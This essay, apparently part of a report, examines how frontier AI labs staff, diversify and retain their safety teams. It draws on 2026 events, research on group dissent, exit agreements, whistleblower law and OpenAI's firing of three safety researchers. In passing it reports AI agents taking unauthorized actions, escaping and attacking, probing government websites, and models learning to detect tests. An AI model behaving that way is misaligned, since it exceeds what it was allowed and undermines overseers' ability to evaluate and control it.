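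Altman, the chief executive, attributed the pause to an accumulation of research findings, including various degrees of misalignment, rather than a single event. Pachocki, the chief scientist, said that some of the new protections went beyond the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written rules for dangerous capabilities. Glaese, the head of research and safety, said that the company was still far from back to normal. None of the three is on record as having ordered the pause. Because some protections went beyond the written rules, the response must have depended at least partly on executives' discretion.

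Anthropic made a similar series of changes after it disclosed three incidents in July. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier environments it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Those criteria are a small example of authority that doesn't depend on belief, because even engineers who thought the danger was exaggerated had to meet them. Mills and Sabin attribute the decisions to the company and don't name anyone who made them.

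Staff pressure may have contributed to the pause. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI, and Nolan writes that the companies paused training partly in response to the growing concern. The incidents happened at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the letter added. Still, the episode gives some support to the idea that united employees can influence executives, especially when they have hard evidence.

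No incident forced Anthropic's next delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

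This is the best evidence from Anthropic that concern shared by its leaders can change a major decision. The commercial sacrifice is harder to measure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster. *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (AiSeek, 2026) adds that smaller internal research projects continued during the delay.

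*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation, which begins "We recently decided". He doesn't say whether "we" means the board, a group of executives or a safety team with the power to insist. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators whose access is similar to that of employees. Amodei says their job is to check that the company keeps its commitments and to report incidents, which should make information harder for executives to ignore. He doesn't mention giving them a right to stop a training run.

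The known facts are therefore consistent with safety teams having a lot of influence over willing executives and no power over unwilling ones. A better test would be a case where a safety team stopped work that the chief executive wanted to continue, but neither company has described one. Decisions to resume work are just as opaque. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, ten days after Altman's remarks about the pause, it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company later paused training again, after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways.

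## Keeping a committed team open to other views

A safety team with influence over training and releases can do damage if it is wrong. It may hold back a harmless model, or spend a year on one danger while missing another. Hiring people for their beliefs probably makes such mistakes more likely, because people who have reached the same conclusion have often read the same arguments and worked in the same places.

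### How agreement limits what a team learns

Suppose five reviewers check a plan for containing a model, and each misses 30% of its flaws. If their oversights are unrelated, all five will miss about one flaw in 400. Now suppose they all learned the subject from the same colleagues, and 20% of flaws are of a kind that none of them knows to look for. If each also misses an eighth of the remaining flaws, each still misses 30% overall, but the team misses 20%, about 80 times as many as before.

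A sixth reviewer with the same training would make almost no difference. A former power station engineer who misses half of all flaws, but not the same ones as the others, would cut the team's misses to 10%. She would score lowest of the six if tested individually, so a company that assesses candidates one at a time would probably reject her.

The numbers are invented. Five people who all thought the risk of catastrophe was nonsense would share blind spots too.

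Agreement can also make people less willing to check their beliefs. Van den Steen's result is that people who share beliefs experiment less and collect less information, and a small example shows one way this can happen. Suppose one researcher is 80% sure that a monitoring method works and another is 80% sure that it doesn't. They could run a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time. Each expects a 74% chance that the result will support their own side, so both want to run it.

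If both researchers are instead 95% sure that the method works, a failed test would lower their confidence only to 68%. They would probably use the method anyway, so the test would seem to them like a waste of two weeks. Two people who were each 80% sure would drop to 31% after a failure, so they would have good reason to test even though they agreed. Agreement is therefore most harmful when people are very confident.

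*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a decision-maker who relies on an adviser for information. An adviser who disagrees with her works harder to find evidence, because he hopes to change her mind, but he is also more selective about what he shows her. Che and Kartik find that she should still choose an adviser whose opinion differs somewhat from her own.

They also found that an adviser who is given the decision can investigate less, since he no longer has to persuade anyone. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, a subordinate who was given authority investigated more. A company that gives its safety team the right to delay a release might therefore still require the team to explain its decision to someone who doubts it.

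A shared view of the danger also affects which projects a team considers important. If everyone expects the worst harm to come from future systems that deceive their developers, the team will ask for little justification of a proposal about deception, but a full justification of one about careless staff with too much access to current models. The reviewers share this view, so they are unlikely to notice that they are treating the proposals differently.

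### Experiments on dissent

To study how groups pool information, psychologists give each member different pieces of the evidence. In a "hidden profile", the best option looks worse to every member until they combine what they know. For example, three people might be choosing between two monitors. All three know the same two advantages of monitor A. Monitor B has three advantages, but each person knows a different one. Everyone starts out preferring A by two advantages to one, but if they shared what they knew, they would prefer B by three to two.

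In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave a problem of this kind to 135 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of four job candidates, and no member could identify the right one from their own information alone. The researchers varied which candidates the members favoured before the discussion.

Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did significantly better, even when every member's first choice was wrong. They did better still when one member already favoured the best candidate. It made no difference whether one person disagreed with two others or all three preferred different candidates. Disagreement helped mainly by making the discussion more intense, and partly by making it less biased.

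The result about wrong preferences is the most useful for a safety team. A sceptic who is mistaken about the risk could still improve the team's decisions, because colleagues would have to share evidence they would otherwise keep to themselves.

Groups in general find it hard to pool what their members know. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups discussed facts that everyone already had far more than facts that only one member knew. Groups facing a hidden profile, in which members must pool their separate facts to find the right answer, were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information.

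A manager who can't find a real dissenter might ask someone to play devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a person who really held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate. In one version the group knew the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, in another it knew the advocate disagreed, and in the third it didn't know the advocate's view. The real dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three.

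The role-play did worse even when the advocate believed the argument. Listeners may dismiss an objection more easily when they know that a manager ordered it. In a related 2001 experiment, reported in *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could even lead people to think of more reasons for their original view.

This warning applies mainly to meetings in which someone takes a turn as the sceptic. It applies much less to technical red teams, who attack a company's safeguards to test them, because a classifier has failed if an attacker gets past it, whatever the attacker believed.

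### From student groups to research teams

Most participants in experiments like these are students who have just met and who work for about an hour on a problem with a known answer. Members of a safety team work together for years, can look things up, and can run another experiment if they don't trust the first. They also don't work from briefing notes that contain a hidden right answer. The exact size of the effect in Schulz-Hardt's groups is therefore a very poor guide to how much a team at OpenAI would gain from hiring a doubter.

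Frontier labs have the conditions that make a hidden profile difficult. A security engineer, a biologist and an alignment researcher each know things the others don't, and a launch deadline leaves them little time to find out what. Established teams may be worse at this than strangers, because their members think they already know what everyone will say.

Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. In *Minority Dissent and Team Innovation*, De Dreu and West (2001) found that teams with more dissent innovated more, but only if members took a large part in decisions. A safety team that hired a sceptic would therefore gain little if it left her out of planning meetings.

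*The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (De Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) pooled 116 studies. Teams with more personal conflict tended to have worse results. Conflict about the work had no strong relationship with performance overall, though the relationship was more favourable when the disagreement didn't turn personal, and when researchers measured performance by decision quality or financial results. These are correlations, and some teams may argue more because they are already failing. The findings suggest that argument is useful when a team has a difficult decision to make and its members can disagree without falling out, but they don't support more argument in every case.

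### DeepMind's late start on present models

DeepMind's safety team gave an unusually direct example of how a shared outlook can hurt a team's work when it admitted that its focus on future systems had probably made it late to some work on present ones. Its example was research inspired by the persona selection model, the idea that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text and that later training picks one of them to be the assistant.

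The team published this in its hiring post, where it hoped to attract people who liked its approach. Hiring them will make the team's working life easier, but will probably also preserve the blind spot. A researcher who thinks the team should spend more time on today's models could have made it less late, but is also the most likely to read the post and apply elsewhere.

DeepMind was delayed by a shared opinion about research strategy, namely that much of the work on current systems won't carry over to dangerous ones. The admission doesn't show that belief in catastrophe was the problem. Plenty of people who are very worried about future AI study present models, and some think it is the best way to prepare. A company could drop every question about risk from its interviews and still hire a team that shares this opinion about strategy.

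DeepMind also has a good defence. It thinks the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic have a rather different outlook, and that much of its own work would not have happened otherwise. Narrow teams can still make a varied field if each one specialises in something different. Researchers could then read each other's work, including DeepMind's papers on debate and other people's on personas.

This works well for published research but badly for decisions about a company's own unreleased models, because only its staff may know that a problem exists. DeepMind expects more of its team's effort to go into applying research, so the team's blind spots would increasingly affect real systems, and rivals wouldn't be there to point them out.

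### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson criticised OpenAI for lacking experience. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. After resigning, he published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic on 3 October, which Reuters covered in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

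Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He objected instead to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge, which the company calls iterative deployment. This approach had served the company well, but he considered it too dangerous for more capable AI. He wanted layers of backup and slow, careful planning, as in aviation and nuclear power, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies don't know how to work this way, "but other people do".

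Robinson's main evidence was the series of attacks by escaped AI agents that began in the summer. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes him attributing such mistakes to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". His complaint resembles Greenwood's joke about the drone safety programme, but Robinson took the catastrophic risk seriously and had spent years as an insider.

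OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. There was some recent evidence that it does hold models back. As Constantin notes, OpenAI had shelved a launch of its Astra model that same week because the model failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving its live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

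The reply answers Robinson's criticism about caution better than the one about expertise. A company can stop a launch and still not know how to design a test environment where one mistake is harmless. More outside testers would help only if they knew something OpenAI's staff didn't.

Robinson's comparison has weaknesses. Aviation got much of its knowledge by investigating fatal crashes, which is a form of trial and error. Nuclear engineers also know a great deal about how a reactor behaves, whereas Robinson himself said that the AI industry hasn't even defined alignment. And AI models are getting better at detecting tests, a problem that reactors don't pose. Someone from the nuclear industry could probably improve OpenAI's containment and incident reporting fairly quickly, but would have no ready-made solution for a model that behaves well only during tests.

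Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Josh Marshall writes that Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 doubtful of both the hype about AI and the predictions of doom. After three years, he had decided that he couldn't be sure the arguments about catastrophe were wrong. He would have struggled with a strict belief test when he was hired, yet he went on to lead the writing of OpenAI's main rules on catastrophic risk. This is only one career, but it shows that initial doubt need not stop someone from doing important safety work.

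Marshall also raises the less flattering possibility that it is hard to work somewhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions. Robinson may have changed his mind because he saw strong evidence, because his colleagues all talked as if the risk were real, or both. Outsiders can't tell which, and Robinson may not be able to either.

If people do absorb their colleagues' views, varied hiring has only a temporary effect. James March modelled this in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). In his simulation, employees learn from an organisation's shared beliefs, and the organisation learns from employees whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. The organisation ends up knowing more when employees adopt the shared beliefs slowly, because if they adopt them quickly, everyone soon agrees and it has nothing left to learn from them.

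March also found that moderate turnover can help. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but what they know is less likely to duplicate what the organisation already has. This result comes from a simulation, so a safety team can't use it to decide how many people to replace each year. But it is a reason to ask new recruits for their criticisms early, before they learn which ones their colleagues consider naive.

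### How varied safety researchers are

Several surveys show wide disagreement among people who study risks from AI. *Existential Risk from AI Survey Results* (Bensinger, 2021) describes a survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. It asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, for reasons such as too little safety research. The 44 who replied gave answers from well below 10% to above 90%. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, but a group with answers this far apart can hardly have a single agreed position on the probability.

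In *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 safety and governance researchers how an AI catastrophe would most likely happen. The 75 who responded disagreed considerably, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. Both surveys are old by the standards of the field, but more recent disagreements are easy to find. Shah doesn't consider catastrophe the default outcome, while Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

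There seems to be less variety in where ideas come from and who works with whom. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and related circles. The community produces much of its knowledge through its own forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues are critical of the community, and they examined how it works rather than surveying its members' opinions.

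*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from major AI conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned more with present harms such as discrimination. About 5% of papers accounted for most of the links between the two. Most researchers in any subject work with others in the same subject, so this doesn't prove that the community is unusually closed. But it makes it seem less likely that DeepMind's late start on present systems was accidental.

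These findings are compatible, because people who learned the subject from the same forums can put the risk at 5% or 90% and still all forget to ask how a hospital or an airline would handle it. Frontier labs don't routinely publish the career histories of their safety staff, so outsiders can't tell how many have run hazardous operations before.

### The case for not reopening the question

A committed team can reasonably reply that it already has plenty of disagreement. Its members argue about timing, methods and whether their company should slow down, and these arguments affect their work, while arguing about whether the danger exists may not. If 25 people spend two hours a week on that question, the team loses more working time than one full-time researcher provides.

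The best evidence for this view comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024), a study of 22 people, some of them worried experts and the others mostly sceptical forecasters with excellent records. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants worked together to find questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

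If motivated people with time set aside couldn't settle the matter, a safety team is unlikely to settle it in casual conversation. The team doesn't need to, because Ruth, whose estimate is 1%, and Owen, whose estimate is 50%, can agree that a monitor has to catch sabotage.

Doubt about one step of the argument can be more useful than doubt about the whole, though. Shah, for example, doubts that a model trained on short tasks would develop ambitions lasting for years, and a colleague who raises that doubt is suggesting an experiment, while one who keeps asking whether AI could really be dangerous is a nuisance. A team could reasonably treat the general question as closed day to day, review it perhaps once a year, and leave the individual steps open all the time.

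### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to hire people who understand the arguments about AI risk, whether or not they believe them, but this may admit fewer doubters than expected. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gather resources. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts like this one.

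An interview that rewards familiarity with the argument would therefore tend to reject sceptics, even if the interviewer didn't care about their conclusions. Sending every candidate a ten-page summary of the argument a week beforehand would reduce the problem, but it would also take up an evening of good candidates' time and help coaches prepare people for the interview. Reading the summary might make some sceptics worried, but Field's survey can't show whether it would, because people who were already worried may have read more.

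Recruiting from other safety-critical industries addresses Robinson's complaint more directly. A good recruit from aviation or nuclear power would know how to investigate a near miss without scaring people into silence, and how to plan for two safeguards failing together. She would also need months to learn how models work, and her colleagues would have to teach her. Some of her habits might be wrong for AI, where a design can change completely within a year. A lone newcomer on a team of 25 is also easy to ignore, so it would probably be better to hire two or three such people at a senior level and ask each for a frank written review of the company's practices within their first three months.

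Outside reviewers take up less of the team's time and don't have to fit in. Japan Today reports that after a White House meeting that autumn, AI executives said they had committed to bringing in outside analysts as part of regulating themselves. But a reviewer needs access to secret models, and the company decides who gets it, so a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. The companies may also choose former employees, who would understand the systems quickly but would probably have the same blind spots as the staff. A company could let someone else choose at least one reviewer, and let that reviewer publish a conclusion without the company's approval. This would slow some launches and might expose security weaknesses, so the reviewers would need to withhold technical details for a while.

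Recording predictions lets a team see where its members disagree without holding another meeting. Suppose a team asks its members how likely it is that any of the company's models will escape from a test environment in the next year. Ruth writes down 10% and Owen 60%. The team can score each forecast by squaring its difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if a model escapes and 0 if none does. Lower scores are better. If a model escapes, Ruth scores 0.81 and Owen 0.16. If none does, Ruth scores 0.01 and Owen 0.36. One question is too few to judge by, but after fifty the team would have a fair idea of whose judgment to trust on similar questions.

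Members should write their forecasts down before they discuss them, so that they don't all adopt the most senior person's number. If 25 people answer 20 questions a quarter and spend ten minutes on each, that takes about 83 hours, or two weeks of one person's time. The larger problem is that the method can't score the question people care about most, since nobody would be alive to check a correct forecast of extinction. Someone with an excellent record on next year's models may have no special insight into systems ten years away. Recorded predictions are still good at revealing overconfidence, which makes a united team stop testing.

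Recruiting experienced outsiders seems the most valuable of these remedies for containment and testing, where people from other industries have the most to teach. Research on future systems has no equivalent industry to recruit from, so a team doing it would gain more from recording predictions and from having colleagues who doubt particular steps of the argument.

### Signs that a team has narrowed

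A team's members have trouble noticing what they all overlook, but some symptoms of a shared blind spot are easier to see. Each symptom can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Nobody can name a project that the team changed or dropped because a colleague objected | The team chooses its projects well |
| Members' private forecasts are very close together, even on uncertain questions | They have all seen the same strong evidence |
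| Most recruits come from the same few employers and training programmes | Few other places teach the necessary skills |
| Members can't state a critic's best argument in a form the critic would accept | They are too busy to follow outside debates |
| Serious incidents keep coming from problems that were on nobody's list | The technology is changing unusually fast |
| New recruits raise many objections in their first months and few afterwards | They have learned the answers |

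To check whether newcomers have been persuaded or have just stopped objecting, a manager can keep a list of each newcomer's early objections and go through it with them a year later. If they can explain what was wrong with most of the objections, the team has probably taught them something. If they still think the objections were right but have stopped mentioning them, the team has lost the benefit of hiring them.

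## Keeping safety staff and letting them object

A researcher who stops raising objections may have changed her mind, given up, or started looking for another job. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how such choices affect one another. His theory applies well to safety teams because a frontier lab needs its most worried researchers both to stay and to object.

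### Exit, voice and loyalty

When an organisation's quality falls, its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Managers can see from exits that something is wrong, but often not what. They learn more from voice, though speaking up takes more effort than leaving and sometimes takes courage.

One of his examples was Nigeria's railways, which performed badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. He argued that the competition had drawn away the customers who would have complained the loudest. The lost income had little effect on the railways because they could rely on public money.

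People who care most about quality lose most when it falls, so they may leave first, and the company then loses its strongest critics. Suppose ten researchers are scored from 1 to 10 by how much they care about safety, with one at each score, and each leaves if her score multiplied by the total drop in the company's standards is more than 16. After a drop of 2 points, the researchers who score 9 and 10 leave, and the team's average score falls from 5.5 to 4.5. If standards then drop another half point because the two loudest critics have gone, the researchers who score 7 and 8 leave too, and the average falls to 3.5.

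Loyalty slows this down, because a loyal member stays longer than the organization's quality alone would justify, hoping to improve it. Her threat to leave also carries more weight because everyone knows she would rather stay. Hirschman also saw that leaving an organization doesn't always free people from the consequences of its failures. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a town with bad public schools, and a researcher who resigns from OpenAI faces the same danger from its models as before. Someone who cares a great deal may therefore have the most reason to stay, as long as she thinks staying changes something.

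She may be wrong about that. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but kept their posts and argued against it in meetings. Their colleagues came to expect the objections, heard them politely and discounted them. This let the doubters feel they had done their duty and everyone else feel they had listened. A safety team that objects to every launch but never stops one is in much the same position.

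### A worried researcher's options

Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical engineer who builds good monitors, learns that her company cut a sabotage test short to meet a launch date. She can say nothing, object inside the company, speak publicly while keeping her job, or leave.

Staying silent is probably the most common choice. When Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees in various industries for a 2003 paper, 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Ruth might also stay silent because she assumes that someone more senior has already complained, and if all her colleagues assume the same, nobody complains.

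An internal objection reaches people who know the confidential facts and can rerun the test the next day. It also leaves Ruth's other options open, since she can object first and resign later but can't easily do the reverse. But managers can ignore her without anyone outside the company knowing.

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks stayed at Anthropic while publicly endorsing much of what Jacob Coxon had written when he resigned. They talked about their beliefs and the state of the field, and Nolan reports that developers had already disclosed the incidents Marks mentioned. Ruth would find it harder to follow their example, because her complaint depends on a confidential fact about one test. A junior engineer also has less protection than a team head whose dismissal would make headlines.

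Researchers can speak more freely after they leave, which was part of the appeal of leaving for Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. He complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024), and he thought people often dismissed urgent warnings from the industry as hype. Daniel Kokotajlo described a similar "chilling effect" on research about AGI risks. He told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

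Some people leave and speak out on the same day. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) calls this "loud quitting" and counts at least four senior people who did it within a week at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One of them, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, published a two-page resignation letter with footnotes. Such a letter gets attention, but the writer loses access to the company's models that day, and their knowledge of those models soon goes out of date.

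### What holds people in place

Belief in the mission keeps some people in jobs they would otherwise leave. Colleagues do too, because the field is small and has few places where someone can discuss an unfinished idea about model deception. But when a respected leader resigns, the remaining staff have one less reason to stay and now have a friend at another employer. This helps explain why people sometimes leave in groups, as Anthropic's founders did.

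Access to advanced models is harder to replace. Frontier labs have models that they haven't released, and an outside researcher usually can't see how a company trained them or read the logs of their internal use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, only six days to investigate. An employee who wants to study the most capable systems can do so in very few places, all of which are building such systems. If outside evaluators get the access to Anthropic that Dario Amodei has promised, researchers will be able to do some of this work without joining a frontier lab.

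Employees also have a financial reason to stay. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Such shares usually vest, meaning the company hands them over gradually, and an employee who leaves early loses those that haven't vested.

If Ruth receives $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, she owns $750,000 of them after 18 months and would give up $1.25 million by leaving. If the share price has tripled, she would give up $3.75 million. The unvested shares also make objecting more expensive. If she thinks a complaint has a 10% chance of getting her fired, its expected cost to her at the tripled price is $375,000, even if the company has never punished anyone for complaining.

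Shorter vesting periods reduce this pressure. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped requiring new employees to stay six months before any shares vested, reportedly so that they could take risks without fearing they would be fired before getting any. A public listing also helps, because staff can eventually sell the shares they already own. In September, Nolan put Anthropic's possible value at close to $2 trillion and OpenAI's target at more than $1 trillion. An early employee who has sold some shares at such prices can object bluntly with less financial risk.

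The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology. In 2025 it estimated how many recruits were still at each company two years after joining.

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

The figures predate the upheavals of 2026 and cover all staff, including salespeople and product engineers. Comparable figures for safety staff don't seem to exist. On a team of 25, the gap between Anthropic's rate and OpenAI's would be about three people after two years. That would matter to the team, but three departures could easily have other causes, such as one popular manager moving elsewhere.

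A high retention rate isn't always a good sign. People may stay because they like the work and can influence it, or because they have $3.75 million in unvested shares and have learned not to raise objections.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, according to a report by Kelsey Piper in Vox that month, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose even the equity that had already vested, which for many was most of what they had earned there.

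Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. He hadn't promised to keep the terms secret, so he could talk about what he was giving up, which helped expose the practice.

In Hirschman's terms, the agreements blocked voice after exit. If the people who care most leave first, their reasons are the ones a company most needs to hear, but OpenAI was paying them to keep those reasons private. The agreements also kept current staff from learning from former colleagues why they had left.

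Sam Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. He may have signed them without reading closely, as executives often do, but his signature makes it harder to believe that he didn't know.

Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers and released people who had already agreed to one, unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Kokotajlo could now keep his equity and speak freely.

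### Two open letters

Thirteen people published a letter on 4 June 2024 asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, one worked at Google DeepMind, and another had previously worked there. Several signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections deal mostly with illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

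They asked AI companies to make four commitments. Companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and would never take away equity in retaliation. They would set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would let staff discuss risks in public as long as the staff protected trade secrets. If no adequate process for reporting concerns existed, they wouldn't punish someone who publicly disclosed confidential information about a risk.

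The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets the employee judge whether the internal process has failed. An employee who is wrong could give a competitor valuable secrets. But if employees had no such right, a company could set up a process that never upholds a complaint and still require them to stay silent.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticizes the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless but offering few details. The vagueness frustrated readers, who couldn't judge how serious the problems were, but it was what one would expect from people who believed that confidentiality agreements barred them from saying more. Someone with a grave secret and someone with only a general worry would have written much the same letter.

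The July 2026 letter was a different kind of protest because its signers, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, objected to the pace of the whole industry and didn't need to reveal a secret to make their case. Their numbers also protected them, since a company that could easily dismiss three researchers couldn't dismiss several hundred without stopping its own work.

Objecting as a group is little help to someone like Ruth, who may be one of only two or three people who know about a particular test. She needs legal protection or an employer she trusts.

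### Whistleblower law in California and the European Union

California and the European Union now protect some employees who report dangers from AI, but their laws cover different people and different complaints.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
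| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and some others |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act or of other listed EU laws |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public |

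California's law partly addresses the concern in the 2024 letter, because it protects employees who report a danger even if it breaks no rule. But the danger must be a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The act also defines protected employees narrowly, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. Other state law does protect any employee who reports illegal conduct to the government or to a superior.

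The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, and tell them each month what the company is doing about the report. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The European rules allow someone to go public if the company and the authorities have failed to act in time, or immediately if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. But they require a suspected breach of law, so a researcher who thinks a lawful plan is reckless gets less protection. The rules are also most useful to people who work in Europe, and much of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic happens in San Francisco.

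Neither law does much to protect an employee who privately raises a concern with an outside researcher, which was the issue when OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff.

### The October 2026 firings

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was its technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. She had coined the word "pacing" for slowing frontier AI so that safety can catch up, the idea behind the July letter, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

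On 1 September The Information described a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that improves its performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. The article reportedly led OpenAI to suspect a leak. It suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted chat service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises later reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

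The subject made a conflict likely, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep the technique secret and a safety researcher had an equally good reason to discuss it. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is one of the few ways to catch it planning something harmful. In July 2025 all three had co-written a paper arguing for preserving this kind of monitoring, though they warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile.

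In a brief public explanation, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and committed a significant breach of trust. On 9 October it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

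The researchers had answered the day before in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leaders. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information and denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to limit METR's access and said colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

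Each also described the reasons OpenAI had given him. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he heard that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any.

Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Her account explains why she still had access, but not what OpenAI thinks she did with it.

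On 22 October, The Wall Street Journal reported the phone checks. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved service but said that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, though they look suspicious. The automatic deletion may also have destroyed the evidence that would have shown who was right.

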